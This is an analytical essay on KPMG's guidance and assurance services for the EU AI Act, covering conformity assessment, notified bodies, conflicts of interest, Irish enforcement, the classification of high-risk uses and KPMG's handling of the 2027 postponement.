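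For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, without a notified body. The software company behind the furniture maker's hiring tool would therefore carry out its own conformity assessment, and the furniture maker, as a deployer, would not have to carry one out.

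Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have stricter rules. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must examine both the provider's quality management and the system's documentation. If the standards are late, providers may have to use a notified body. Exceptions apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

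AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure of the product's own safety law. This often involves a notified body, because the AI counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside check. But some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow European standards, and the European Union made clear in the Omnibus that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option.

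Under certain conditions, the Omnibus also lets notified bodies that already work under these product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the high-risk rules for products start to apply. To continue after that, notified bodies will need an appointment under the AI Act.

The hiring and credit-scoring tools in KPMG's guides therefore do not need an outside assessment. Their providers can choose to buy AI assurance, but they still have to carry out the legal assessment themselves. A favourable report from KPMG may be useful evidence, but the provider remains responsible for complying with the law.

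There are good reasons to buy assurance anyway. A bank, for example, may not want to rely on a software company's assessment of its own product. The Act also leaves gaps. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices need no outside check under medical device law, even when a failure could be fatal, so the Act does not classify AI in them as high-risk on that basis. A hospital that orders such a device might reasonably want an independent test.

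### Certificates and notified bodies

KPMG's Swiss firm also offers accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Its auditors first examine the client's documents and then use interviews and technical tests to check whether the client does what they describe. The client corrects any faults before KPMG issues the certificate, which is valid for three years with yearly follow-up audits.

The firm says that the certificate can serve as "a practical basis for demonstrating compliance with the EU AI Act". The certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI, which should make it easier to produce the records the Act requires, but it does not show that any particular AI system meets the Act's requirements. Providers want a legal presumption that they comply, which comes instead from following European standards that the EU has listed for this purpose in its Official Journal.

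Accreditation bodies also treat the two kinds of work differently. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the preferred standard for notified bodies under the AI Act is the one for certifying products, because assessors have to examine technical documentation as well as management. Organisations that certify management systems normally work under another standard. The Swiss firm's paper also misdates the law. It is from July 2026 but refers to "the upcoming EU AI Act" and says the Act enters into force in February 2025.

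No KPMG firm describes itself as a notified body under the AI Act in its material on these services. For comparison, the testing company DEKRA states in its publication *EU AI Act* that it holds accreditation under the Act to assess biometric systems.

### Adviser and assessor

By 2026 a company could learn about its duties from a KPMG guide, pay KPMG to help it comply and then pay KPMG to assess the result. Critics of such arrangements worry that each role can distort the others. A firm that sells compliance work benefits if its guides make the duties look broad. KPMG's 2024 guide overstated who needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, though probably by mistake. Such a firm also has a reason to find faults when it assesses a new client and to overlook them when it assesses controls it designed.

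KPMG's own descriptions show how close auditing and consulting are. On one web page, the Dutch firm offers both independent audits and help designing the measures an audit would examine. It also offers to check whether a client is ready for "an external audit", without saying that another firm would have to carry out that audit. In Singapore, every assessment comes with consulting advice, from KPMG or a partner. The Australian firm goes furthest, listing strategy, business cases and the installation of security tools as assurance services in KPMG's *AI Assurance*, though most people would call them consulting.

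EU legislators addressed this problem for notified bodies. According to the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. It must also avoid any activity, particularly consultancy, that could compromise its independence as an assessor. The AI Act has no such rule for voluntary assurance. Jacobs and colleagues note that some scholars think even notified bodies are too close to the companies they assess, because they are private organisations under contract to those companies.

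KPMG's brochures partly address the objection by warning that "some or all of the services" may not be permissible for KPMG's audit clients, because independence rules restrict what auditors can sell to companies whose accounts they audit. But a company with a different auditor is free to buy both readiness advice and AI assurance from KPMG. The accounting profession's ethics code also requires independence in formal assurance work other than audits, but it does not treat general advice as assurance, whatever a firm calls it.

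KPMG also argues that AI is too complicated for one kind of specialist. Its Dutch firm puts data scientists, auditors, lawyers, and IT and ethics specialists in one team. Rob Fisher, KPMG's global vice chair of advisory, made a broader case for "an integrated AI readiness and assurance approach" in a statement that Bramwell quotes. The argument for mixed teams is convincing, since an auditor who does not understand machine learning could miss a serious fault in a hiring tool, and a data scientist could miss a breach of employment law. But it does not show that the firm that helped build a system's controls should also assess the system.

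A client can avoid most of the conflict of interest by hiring one firm to prepare it and another to assess it. According to KPMG, Schellman Compliance, an accredited outside certification body, certified the KPMG US firm's own AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001.

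## Guidance in 2025 and 2026, and comment on rules outside the EU

The AI Act began to apply while KPMG was building up its assurance business. By 2026 advisers had the final law and official drafts explaining it, so they had less excuse for mistakes like those in KPMG's 2024 guides. KPMG's Irish firm published two web articles in 2026, one on Ireland's plans for enforcing the Act and the other on the Irish bill and the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

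### Ireland's enforcement law

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but each country has to choose the authorities that enforce it and give them powers. Ireland published an outline of its law, the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, on 4 February 2026, according to BDO's *EU AI Act – how it will work*.

In its article on the outline, KPMG's Irish firm explained that existing regulators would police AI in their own fields and a new AI Office of Ireland would coordinate them. BDO names the Central Bank, the media regulator and the Health Products Regulatory Authority among these regulators. KPMG warned that several authorities could take an interest in the same AI system, share information and investigate together. For example, both the Central Bank and the data protection authority might examine a bank's credit-scoring tool, so the bank's privacy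 and risk teams would need to give the same account of it.

KPMG was less exact about what the bill does. It wrote that the bill would "give effect in Irish law" to the AI Act, which could suggest that companies' duties depend on the Irish law. *What the EU AI Act means for companies operating in Ireland*, by IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, says the bill gives effect only to the parts of the Act that need national supervision and enforcement. KPMG's second article correctly states that the bill creates no obligations beyond the Act.

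KPMG also predicted that proof of compliance would "increasingly become a condition of market access". The law will require this for high-risk systems, which a provider may not sell without a conformity assessment. For other AI, such as a tool that drafts advertising copy, the prediction is a guess about what customers will demand, and KPMG offered no evidence.

The article ends with an 18-month plan in which a company spends three months mapping its AI systems and checking its records, six months designing and piloting controls, and nine months extending them to all its products and preparing for inspections. KPMG did not compare this plan with the Act's deadlines. A company that started when KPMG published the plan would still have been piloting its controls on 2 August 2026, when the rules for Annex III systems were then due to apply. It would finish in August 2027, so the plan meets the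 deadline only because the EU postponed those rules to December 2027.

The government approved the bill's publication on 17 June 2026, and it completed its Second Stage in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, a week later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). The law came into operation on 31 July, according to the firm's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). KPMG's advice to prepare early for Irish enforcement was therefore sound, even though the high-risk rules were delayed.

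### Which uses are high-risk

KPMG Ireland's second article, *EU AI Act: From regulation to reality* (2026), deals mainly with the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission published on 19 May. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law and include many examples, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and in September its help page still described the guidelines as a draft.

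The article's main advice is to classify AI "at the level of each use case, not just the AI system", according to both intended purpose and actual use. This makes sense for a company that uses AI, because an office assistant that drafts letters in one department may be ranking job applicants in another. An inventory with a single line for "office assistant" would miss the second use.

The advice is less accurate as a description of the law. Under the draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends for it, and the provider has to judge this before the system goes on the market. If any intended purpose is on the Annex III list, the system is high-risk unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. Actual use matters under a separate rule. The European Commission notes in the general part of the guidelines that a deployer can take on the provider's duties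 if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

If a provider presents a general assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, which KPMG's web page does not mention. Ruling them out in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material contradicts this. In 2024 KPMG predicted that suppliers would tighten their terms of use, but under the Commission's reading they would also have to change how they advertise.

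The European Commission would sometimes treat several tools as one system. Suppose one program extracts facts from CVs, a second scores them and a third drafts a shortlist. The three would count as one system if together they materially influence decisions about candidates, even if the first program would be exempt on its own. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions. KPMG's page leaves this out as well, while Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act: Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a note by another Irish adviser, includes it among its main points.

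### Why human sign-off is not enough

KPMG also warned that companies cannot avoid the high-risk class through "superficial controls, such as human sign-off alone". This is correct, because a manager who approves every shortlist does not change the purpose of the software that produced it. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can hardly use that oversight to argue that its system is not high-risk.

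Human involvement may still help a provider that claims one of the four exceptions to show that the AI does only minor or preparatory work. The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. Software that sorts university applications by level of study can qualify, because it does not judge the applicants. Ranking applications, or labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", does not count as a narrow procedural task. Recommending a decision in a particular case does not count as preparatory work, even if a person makes the final choice.

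In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to check whether its recruiters depart from their usual pattern of decisions. The exception appears to cover this use unless the tool evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which counts as profiling. KPMG's warning about sign-off would not help here, because the tool profiles the company's own staff.

KPMG's summary of the other way AI can be classed as high-risk is too broad. It covers AI "embedded in regulated products (such as medical devices, machinery)" but leaves out the Act's limits on which AI in those products counts as high-risk. The AI Omnibus also made the machinery example out of date.

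### How KPMG handled the postponement

In the same article, KPMG told organisations to "move now" and warned that those that delay "risk facing tight timelines". On 30 July 2026, the web page did not mention that the high-risk rules had been postponed. A reader who knew only the original date could have thought that the rules for hiring and credit scoring would apply within days.

Information about the delay was easy to find. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) had covered the proposal the previous November, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The new dates also appear in the general part of the guidelines that KPMG was summarising. Arthur Cox put them in a table near the top of its note, though it gave the original date for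 AI in regulated products a year too early.

KPMG's competitors dealt with the delay directly. In January 2026, when the delay was still a proposal, PwC's *EU's Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* (2026) told companies "don't pump the brakes on compliance". It set out the proposed dates and explained the risk that legislators might not agree before August. Some of its details are now out of date. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once it decided that the necessary standards and guidance were ready, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest, but the final law fixes the dates.

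In May, after the political deal, Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) gave the new date for Annex III systems and advised companies to use the extra time to build their governance. It also noted that nobody had explained what would happen if the technical standards were late again.

PwC and Deloitte give similar advice and have the same commercial interest as KPMG in keeping clients working on compliance. But they tell readers how much time they have, so readers can decide whether to hire help now or in a year. The omission did not extend to the whole KPMG network, since KPMG Law Germany updated its article for the Omnibus.

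Even so, delays to the standards for high-risk AI are a good reason to start early. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of these standards, on quality management. If the others arrive late in 2027, providers will have only weeks or months to apply them. That would justify a warning about tight timelines, but KPMG's page does not mention the standards.

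The page also omits the deadline of 2 August 2026, which really was close. From that date, companies had to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot and had to label deepfakes. Deloitte pointed out that any new system for generating text or images would also have to mark its output from then. This was the deadline that mattered most for companies that run a customer chatbot, and there are many more of them than companies that sell high-risk software.

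Neither of the Irish firm's two articles discusses the code of practice for GPAI models, a voluntary compliance guide for providers of those models. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to official standards, but Marcelin notes that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Since 31 July 2026, companies that build on someone else's model have been able to use a Commission complaints channel if the supplier will not give them the information they need, as McCann FitzGerald reported. The channel partly addresses the weak position of such companies, which KPMG described in 2024.

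### Old pages still online

Some KPMG firms left their 2024 explainers online with few or no changes. The Luxembourg firm's web version, *Decoding the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, was partly up to date in June 2026. It said the Act had become law and gave the correct months for the bans and the GPAI rules, but it still described rules that had applied for months as "set to apply". Its date for most other duties, August 2026, was correct under the law at the time, although legislators had already agreed to postpone the high-risk rules.

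KPMG's Singapore firm had not updated its page by late June 2026, when it still told readers that the EU had reached a "provisional agreement" and that the Act was "set to be finalised in 2024". This contradicted the firm's announcement of its assurance service a month earlier, which treated the Act as existing law.

The page does not explain when the Act applies to a company outside the EU, which is a more serious gap for a Singapore exporter. The exporter needs to know this before using any of the advice on risk levels. The full guide does explain it.

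KPMG's Swiss firm called the Act "upcoming" in its certification paper, and a page selling its services still used that word in August 2026. A company unfamiliar with the law might not realise that several of the Act's duties already apply.

### Surveys as an argument for regulation

The Luxembourg and Singapore pages repeat two figures from *Trust in artificial intelligence*, a survey by KPMG Australia and the University of Queensland. Three in five people were wary of trusting AI systems, and 71 percent expected AI to be regulated. In the 2024 guide, KPMG used these figures to support its claim of a "critical need for guardrails and legislation".

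The figures are weaker support than they look, because people can expect regulation without wanting it, and those who want some regulation may not want this law. The web pages also add a causal claim that the percentages alone cannot establish. The guide reports the two results side by side, but KPMG's Luxembourg page describes the wariness as "leading 71 percent to expect regulatory measures".

KPMG then introduced the December 2023 deal on the AI Act with the words "In response", implying that the EU was acting on the survey and on technology executives' calls for regulation. The survey is from 2023, but a timeline in the same guide shows that the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Public concern may well have influenced the negotiations, but showing this would require other evidence. KPMG also uses the survey to support regulation that it sells help with, although the university's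 involvement makes the survey more credible than purely in-house research.

### A global standard?

In 2024 KPMG expected the AI Act to become "the de-facto new global standard for AI regulation", with "divergence in the US and possibly the UK". It compared the Act to the GDPR, which also binds companies outside the EU. The two laws have a similar legal reach, but the Act would become a global standard only if other governments copied it or companies followed it even where they are not obliged to.

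The forecast about the United States was right. In *Regulatory Insights* (2025), a recap of the third quarter of 2025, KPMG's US firm described a shift from federal rules towards "self-regulation" by industry. The firm expected separate national standards for fields such as healthcare and energy, and test programmes that let companies try out AI under an agency's supervision. In its AI Action Plan, the federal government had told agencies to revise or rescind rules that might hinder AI, and recommended considering a state's AI laws when awarding federal funds.

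The states were busier, and KPMG counted more than 1,000 AI bills in their 2025 sessions. About 10 percent became law, mostly to protect consumers. KPMG called this a small number, but it means roughly 100 new state laws in a year. An American company therefore faces many narrow rules instead of one general law like the EU's. Britain has not adopted a general AI law either, so KPMG's more cautious guess about the UK has held up so far.

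The larger claim has much less support. The rules for high-risk systems, which are the core of the Act, do not yet apply to anyone, so there is little practice for other countries to follow. The EU has also softened the Act through the Omnibus, which PwC traces to a 2024 report on European competitiveness that found the EU's digital rules too fragmented and burdensome. And according to McCann FitzGerald, an expert report for the Commission's AI Office acknowledged in July 2026 that most developers of the most advanced models are based outside the EU. The EU can influence them through access to its market, but it lacks the United States' advantage of having such developers based at home.

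KPMG treats the Act as one of several sets of rules in its assurance services, and does not name it in all of them. PwC goes further and recommends a "regulation-agnostic" system of governance, built on principles that the main frameworks share. The forecast will be easier to test after December 2027, when providers of high-risk systems have to decide whether to build a separate version for the EU.
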